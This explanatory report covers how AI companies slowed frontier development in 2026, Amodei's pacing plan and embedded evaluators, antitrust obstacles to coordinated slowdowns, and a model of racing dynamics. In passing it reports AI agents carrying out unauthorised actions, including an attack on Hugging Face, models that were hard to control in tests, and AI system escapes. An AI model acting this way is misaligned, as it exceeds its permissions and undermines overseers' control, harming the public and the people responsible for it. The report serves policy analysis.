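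On 28 September, while training was paused, OpenAI said it was also delaying a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Customers could still use the existing models.

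Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Also in September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI paused for the second time. OpenAI therefore gave up more than Anthropic did to slow down that month.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Incidents had prompted the training pauses of the summer and September, but Amodei said none had prompted this delay.

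Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and Amodei expected this to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). But he was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build Anthropic's models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had moved in the preceding months.

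Amodei also announced the halt to general releases and the limit on staff use of one frontier model. The halt came three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and customers kept access to both. Anthropic will therefore lose little if it improves its filters against misuse before its next model would have been ready to sell.

As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei thinks the law should require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay in the days after his announcement, and Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google had kept updating their models frequently.

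### How a six-week delay can shrink to a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* the day after Amodei's essay and stressed that Anthropic was continuing its other research.

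The estimate is so small because pretraining is only one part of the work. While the large run is delayed, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing new methods on smaller models and improving the models they already have. They can also use the chips that pretraining would have occupied. When the large run begins in January, they can apply what they have learned.

A simple calculation, not the group's own, shows how this could happen. Suppose the delayed model would make Anthropic's researchers 10% faster than their existing models do. If they go without it for 42 days, they lose about four days of progress. If smaller experiments make up a third of that loss, the researchers end up less than three days behind.

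The same forecasters think the 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week training delay, because the delay happens once, while the wait would apply to each new frontier model and slow the use of each model to help build the next. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, they estimate that it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has not promised to keep to it for that long.

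The estimate of two to three days may be too low. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the delay. The calculation also assumes that dangerous capabilities will arrive some time after Anthropic's next model. If the next model is itself dangerous, postponing it by six weeks could postpone the danger by nearly as long. This is plausible because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

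The figure also covers only the delay to pretraining. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models should slow capabilities further and speed up safety work. Even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have without the delay, the world would be safer if Anthropic had used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal. The forecasters want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, so they are holding Anthropic to a demanding standard.

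Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. He and the forecasters can both be right, since he was measuring what Anthropic might lose to its competitors and they were measuring how much time everyone gains. A company acting alone with a three-month lead could give up half of it and postpone the danger by only three days, which helps explain why Amodei wants others to slow down too.

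Even a complete stop would have had a small effect compared with the speedup in AI development. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At double speed, a company that stopped work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it would previously have made in 92 weeks.

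### Whether the laboratories gave anything up

These were arguably real sacrifices. OpenAI slowed its most capable model while its main competitor was publicly saying it didn't need to pause. Anthropic took engineers away from work that brings in customers. The US government didn't order either company to stop, and President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that laboratories take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

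Sceptics can answer that, until November, the companies paused training only after their models had caused trouble. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and carrying on as before would have risked more. The company was also losing safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that even more researchers would have left without a pause. An online commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

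But an incident did not by itself force a company to stop training. Meta had also disclosed an autonomous hack by one of its models that summer, yet by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced pausing any training. A promise to pause is supposed to make a company stop after a serious incident, so OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping, even if continuing would have been hard to defend.

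The timing was sometimes convenient. In early September, as Altman was raising the idea of a voluntary pause with his staff, demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity so badly that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, is suspicious of OpenAI's new caution for this reason. A company short of chips gives up less by training more slowly, because it can use the chips to serve customers. However, nobody has shown that OpenAI paused to free up chips for customers, and its first pause came well before the shortage.

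Readers of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised a similar doubt about Anthropic. One wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on further training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. The risk of exposure is some protection, but outsiders have no schedule from before the delay to compare with the new one. A third reader thought that moving researchers to safety work was a sacrifice whatever happened to the schedule.

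Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay doesn't rule out a worrying discovery. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Such findings would give a company a strong reason to protect its weights better, but there is no public evidence that they caused the delay.

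The pauses were also good publicity. Nolan noted in September that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its stock market debut, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

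The rise in the share price makes the delay less convincing as a costly signal, an act that is credible because it would be expensive to fake. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its position, the price should have fallen. They may have thought the delay was trivial, or that better security was worth six weeks. One day's trading can't settle which, and Amodei couldn't have been sure beforehand how they would react. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's wider record mixed. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances.

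Many employees at both companies thought this was not enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

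An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Six days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned that it had delayed a model's pretraining. The delay was therefore not a reaction to the essay, though the same worries inside the company may have prompted it.

If the employees are right, the companies gave up less than it appears by withholding these models, because they had no safe product to sell. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would make it harder for outsiders to misuse them, but as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

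## Proposals in 2026 to slow down together, and the obstacle of competition law

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Dario Amodei wants to gain far more time. He wrote in his September 2026 essay that with "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could make a disaster much less likely. No company can gain that much time alone, so he proposed that companies, and eventually governments, slow down together. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic and three of its competitors, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

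### Amodei's three steps

Amodei calls his plan "pacing", which means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models without halting training. He gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

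He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when Musk and others asked for one. Models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

The first step of his plan is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what other companies did, and asked governments to require it of them.

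The other two steps depend on other companies and on governments. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their controls on chip exports. By September, Anthropic had promised to let outsiders monitor how fast it went, but he had not said that it would slow down if nobody joined it.

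Amodei's critics asked why he should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that keeps it in the lead. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale.

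### The promise to admit evaluators

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman quickly agreed that OpenAI would match the first step of giving evaluators the access an employee has, and said details would come soon. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. Employees of AI companies have also supported the idea in an open letter on pacing.

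Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic has no veto over their findings.

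Anthropic can, however, remove the evidence behind those findings. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to tell readers that redactions had affected the report. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

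That is a fair reason, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same. But Amodei described evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and under this arrangement OpenAI would have to rely on METR's account of how fast Anthropic was moving. OpenAI might accept that, because METR also works with OpenAI. The arrangement also has a legal advantage, because competition authorities worry less when an independent body collects rivals' secrets and publishes only its conclusions than when rivals show each other their plans.

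It is less clear how far OpenAI has kept its own promise. METR and Redwood Research did their pilot review of its internal systems before Altman first mentioned matching Anthropic, and a single review falls short of the continuous access he promised.

Even if both companies did everything they promised, embedded evaluators would be unable to impose penalties on them. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies in his newsletter that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which matters more now that the company has public shareholders, but it can't fine Anthropic or order it to stop a training run.

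### Why an agreement between rivals can be illegal

The main American law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids separate companies to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. A court can find an agreement even if the companies signed nothing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court said it was enough that film distributors knew they were being invited to act together and went along with the plan.

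Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal in themselves, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. If the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, a court won't ask whether they had a good reason. AI companies compete largely by improving their models, so an agreement to release better models more slowly would leave customers paying the same for less. A court might see this as limiting output, or it might instead apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

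Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. Amodei argues for pacing partly because "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" makes AI more dangerous. He may well be right, but his argument is very close to the one the Court rejected.

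Authorities have also acted against companies for holding back technology together. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a Justice Department suit accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those delays hurt the public, whereas an AI slowdown is supposed to protect it, but the slowdown would still involve rivals agreeing not to outdo each other.

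Agreements on how to test a model or report an accident are legally much safer than agreements on speed. Competitors in many industries write safety standards together, and courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. The second step of Amodei's plan combines standards with limits on progress, and the limits cause most of the legal difficulty.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield anticipated this problem in *AI and Antitrust* (2021). Working mainly from European law, they examined ways AI companies might cooperate on safety, including clauses like OpenAI's promise to stop competing and start assisting, and asked where each might break competition rules. They concluded that the conflict was real but that companies could avoid much of it by designing their cooperation carefully. OpenAI, for example, could lawfully have shut down its own research at any time. But its Charter left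 the details to agreements with the other project, and an agreement under which one leading laboratory leaves the market and hands its staff or computing power to another would attract any competition authority's attention.

A company that slows down by itself is much safer legally, because section 1 applies only to agreements. It can announce its decision and hope that others copy it. If they do, that alone doesn't prove an agreement, since they may all be responding to the same danger. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need to allege more than similar behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore took little legal risk with their training pauses.

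Conditional promises carry more antitrust risk. One leading AI company has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". According to a discussion of this statement in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a coordinated pause raises the antitrust problem most acutely. A promise to stop if others stop is the most useful kind for ending a race, because no company has to fall behind to keep it. But it is also an offer to competitors, and once they accept it, a plaintiff can call the result an agreement.

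### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the name by then of Musk's AI company) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the four companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for.

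Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, secret witnesses or minutes of meetings. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay of 12 September was the offer, and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis were the acceptance.

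The plaintiffs also argue that the companies asked about a waiver because they knew they were coordinating, and that they went ahead without one. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

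This puts careful companies in an awkward position, since asking whether a plan is legal becomes evidence that they knew it wasn't. But Amodei's request for permission to hold certain conversations doesn't show that he had already held them, and Altman's remark could mean that OpenAI would begin with work that needs no exemption, such as giving evaluators access.

Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it points to private contact between the companies before the public exchange. That contact could be illegal if they spent weeks discussing when to release models, though discussing how to test them would be ordinary.

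The public replies are weaker evidence of an agreement. Musk promised nothing, and Altman's one definite promise concerned evaluators, who don't slow anything down by themselves. No executive named a speed, a date or a model to hold back. The companies' later behaviour doesn't look much like an agreement either, since Anthropic kept releasing models while OpenAI paused training in late September. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much value a subscription lost because a better model arrived late, which is hard to measure.

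The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented their safety worries, nor do they object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that it would be dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies that profit from AI. But his clients want three times their damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, neither of which would bring regulation closer.

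Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. Lawyers must consider the cost of defending it, the internal messages their company might have to hand over, and the chance of owing triple damages to millions of customers. They may advise against a meeting that a court would eventually have found harmless.

### What a waiver would change

Amodei wanted the American government to mediate between the companies, "or at least enable" them to talk. How much protection a waiver gave would depend on who issued it. The Justice Department can already review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue, but customers like the four plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption that protected the companies from both kinds of lawsuit. The president has a narrower option under the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements for national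 defence and gives the companies that join them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

An American waiver would not apply in Europe, where all these companies have customers. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable guidance since then on standards among competitors covers sustainability. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal and defend it later if the Commission disagrees.

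Frontier companies may need an antitrust waiver less often than the debate implies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), an antitrust lawyer argues that they have more room for joint safety work than people assume, because existing legal routes offer various degrees of protection and oversight. This supports Altman's view that work could start at once, at least on testing and evaluators. A shared limit on model capabilities would be much harder to protect this way.

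Some opponents think the companies want a waiver for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own rules for safety talks until the government takes charge. The Trump administration is also suspicious and has called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their business from newcomers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow down together, which is broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

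The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully discuss the timing of their models could easily move on to discussing prices or ways of keeping smaller rivals out. But a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would weaken their lead by helping everybody behind them catch up. The leaders would gain most from rules that also held back their followers. Whether an exemption protects the public or the companies therefore depends largely on which companies it covers and who else takes part in their discussions.

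### What Washington was willing to do

On social media, President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. He said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune. That made an exemption unlikely and ruled out the mediation Amodei had asked for.

Two and a half weeks after the essay, on 29 September, Trump and the leading companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which is close to the first step of Amodei's plan. On 3 December the White House set a timetable for the pledge, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for companies'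 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these measures limits how fast a company may train or release models. An auditor who visits every few months also sees much less than an evaluator who works inside the company. Still, the Accord brought Meta and Nvidia into an arrangement that had begun with two laboratories. Companies also look less like a private cartel when they sign commitments with the government than when they answer each other on social media.

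The third step also had a small start. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced around a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't commit either country to a slower pace, and neither could verify such a commitment without seeing far more of the other's work.

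### The two proposals of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a new proposal. Amodei now wanted legislation and outlined five principles for it. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

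Legislation avoids the antitrust problem almost entirely. A company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The plaintiffs in *Buist* accept this. Amodei had asked in September for permission to coordinate, and was now asking the government to set the limits itself.

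His most specific speed limit is a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. He prefers this to a fixed pause because it would slow research little while AI contributes little to it, and much more as self-improvement takes off. If a new model would make researchers 10% faster, a 90-day wait would leave them about eight days behind where they would have been. If it would make them twice as fast, the same wait would leave them 45 days behind. The wait would also give people time to study each new model before it helped design its successor.

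The wait would not stop the company from training the new model or using older ones. Inspectors would also have to tell capabilities research apart from safety research, which often uses the same tools and sometimes produces the same results. Embedded evaluators would do this work, so the speed limit depends on another of Amodei's principles.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", rather than a waiting period. They also said companies should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their explanation that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

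OpenAI went further than Amodei's proposal in one respect, by accepting that some AI might be too capable to build even if it behaved well. But it didn't specify a limit or say who would enforce one. It also wrote that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. People can already do more with AI than without it. If that counts as becoming more capable, each better model helps to justify a higher limit for the next one.

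In a post about a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended measuring progress towards a limit by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each token, or word fragment, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a better model has a lower score. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about two, equivalent on average to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

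Pachocki gave those figures as a forecast of where surprises might come, not as the limit. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of such a milestone was a successor to the practice of reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. His proposal is considerably more specific than the 30 November statement.

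The measure has a flaw that matters when rivals have to share it. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 140 for each. A company that splits the passage into 200 tokens gets an average score of 0.7 per token, and a company that splits it into 280 gets 0.5. If the limit were 0.7, the second company would seem to have passed it when the first had only just reached it. The companies could solve this by averaging over characters instead of tokens and using the same hidden text.

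A limit on perplexity would also miss part of what makes models dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the proposed measure as essentially the pretraining score and considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can make a model much better at hacking or at pursuing a goal for hours. OpenAI's pause in the summer concerned reinforcement learning, so the company knows that this later stage can also be dangerous.

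Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal measurements with the proposal, though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" The comparison was fair, given Anthropic's redactions earlier that month. Companies can't keep to a common limit unless they know where the others stand, and in November OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic to disclose some of that information.

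### Whether either proposal amounts to a pause

Critics doubted that either proposal would make much difference. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Anyone who, like the AI Futures Project, wants AI research to stop while governments negotiate would also find Amodei's plan too weak, because it would let companies keep training ever more capable models.

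Amodei answers that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits or wait longer for them, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The first reason applies to stopping alone or with only other democracies. It is a weak objection to a pause that China also joined and that both sides could verify. The third step of his own plan might lead to such a pause.

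OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing science, medicine and defence against cyberattacks. It also argued that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. In response to those who think it would never stop, OpenAI said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. This sounds more absolute than anything in its April principles. But unless the companies first agreed on what counts as surrendering control, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system it wanted to build would do so.

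OpenAI's plan is also more exposed to competition law than Amodei's. If the laboratories agreed among themselves on how good their best products could be, they would be doing roughly what the *Buist* plaintiffs already accuse them of. Altman thought in September that companies could start without an antitrust exemption, and he was probably right about evaluators. But OpenAI would need the government either to impose a shared limit on capability or to protect an agreement on one.

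Neither was close at the start of December. Washington had asked for auditors but not for a slower pace, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

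## Which promises were tested and why most of them weakened

Until governments can enforce limits on AI development, the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would depend on companies keeping their word. Their record is hard to judge, because they withdrew or stopped mentioning some of their most demanding promises before those promises required anything of them.

### What counts as a test

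A promise is really tested when four conditions hold. The event that triggers it has to occur. The company has to give something up to keep it, because companies often do what requires no sacrifice whether or not they have promised to. The company also has to be able to break it. xAI could not have broken the six-month pause that Musk called for in March 2023, because it had no model to pause. Finally, outsiders have to be able to see what the company did.

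The main promises, and some statements that fell short of promises, compare as follows:

| Promise or statement | Trigger | Who judges | Did the trigger occur? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018): stop competing and assist | A careful, value-aligned project comes close to AGI first | OpenAI | Disputed; public evidence doesn't show it | Kept competing and left the promise out of its 2026 principles |
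| Anthropic's reported intention to stay behind the frontier (2021–22) | None; it applied to every release | Anthropic, though anyone could compare released models | Applied throughout | Held back Claude in 2022; advertised Claude 3 as the leader in 2024 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023): pause if safeguards are late | A model reaches a danger level before its safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Not as far as outsiders know | Added safeguards before releasing Claude Opus 4; withdrew the promise in February 2026 |
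| Version 3 of that policy (2026): delay in some circumstances | A "highly capable" model, plus strong evidence that rivals are far behind or careful | Anthropic | Apparently not in full | Delayed a training run but called the delay voluntary |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: safeguards during development | A model may have a Critical capability | OpenAI | Yes, in August 2026 | Slowed work on Astra, then released it about a month later |
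| Seoul commitments (2024): don't build or deploy the model | Safeguards can't keep a risk below the company's own threshold | Each company | No company has said so | No company has publicly dropped a model for this reason |
| Safe Superintelligence's plan (2024): sell nothing before superintelligence | None; it applies until the company succeeds | Safe Superintelligence | Applied throughout | Had announced no product by early December 2026 |
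| Hassabis's support for a joint pause (2026) | All the other big AI companies are willing to pause | Nobody named | No | Google kept developing models |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators (2026) | None | Each company | Applied from September | Anthropic admitted METR in October; OpenAI has not shown that it gives continuous access |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a model for capabilities research (2026) | Anthropic finishes training a new frontier model | Anthropic | Not since the promise, as far as outsiders know | Nothing yet required |

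OpenAI's slowdown of Astra comes closest to meeting all four conditions. A published rule required it, and it affected the company's most capable model. OpenAI could probably have decided that Astra was below the threshold without outsiders finding out. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how much it slowed Astra down.

Anthropic's reported intention to stay behind the frontier was the most clearly tested, because anyone could read the Claude 3 advertisements. If Anthropic did promise this, it broke the promise. Safe Superintelligence has kept to its plan for more than two years, but it has given up little by not selling a product because it has no finished one.

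The two most demanding promises weakened as their triggers came closer. OpenAI left the stop-and-assist clause out of its principles when Anthropic was about level with OpenAI. Two weeks after saying it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. This could mean that companies drop promises to avoid keeping them, or that they think hard about a promise only when it is about to apply.

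### The incentive to race

Companies that all fear a disaster can still make one likely by competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

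Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of winning without a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its chance of winning safely to about 40.3%. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both continue until they reach 0.5, where a further cut no longer helps. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has only a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both had taken complete precautions.

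With n teams, the chance of disaster in this version is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. If µ and e stay at 1, the chance is 67% with three teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is close to what OpenAI offered in its Charter. But a merger helps less when there are many competitors. It lowers the risk from 67% to 50% when three teams become two, but only from 80% to 75% when five become four. This supports OpenAI's best argument against stepping aside, that other companies would still be racing.

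Reducing enmity can help more. In the two-team example, halving it removes the risk completely. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, says that enmity between real labs has grown, and blames the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

The most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. In the example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. In the latter case, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because a rival that took none could otherwise overtake it. This complicates Amodei's plan, in which evaluators would help companies check on each other. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams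 to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing encourages secrecy, which also makes public debate about the risks harder.

The same numbers can be used to estimate what one company's promise might achieve, a question *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't address. If one team binds itself to complete precautions and the other knows it, the second team does best with a safety level of about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut safety so far to win. It wins two times out of three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The first team's chance of winning safely rises from 25% to 33%. But once its rival has become more careful, the first team could raise that chance to about 43% by secretly cutting its own safety to 0.7. One company's restraint can therefore help everyone, including itself, but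 only if the company can't easily break its promise.

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real laboratories release one AI system after another, and the company in second place can still earn billions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which careful teams give up some of their payoff and move more slowly, and it distinguishes races that will end soon from those that will end much later. Companies that meet repeatedly can reward each other's restraint or retaliate against rivals that show none. A losing laboratory can also cause harm, as the escapes of several companies' AI systems in 2026 showed, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can cause a disaster.

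Safety can also make a product better. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, argued that systems need at least some kinds of safety to work in the real world. A company under pressure would therefore keep the precautions that customers value and cut the others. Many of the pledges required holding back a finished model, which does nothing for customers.

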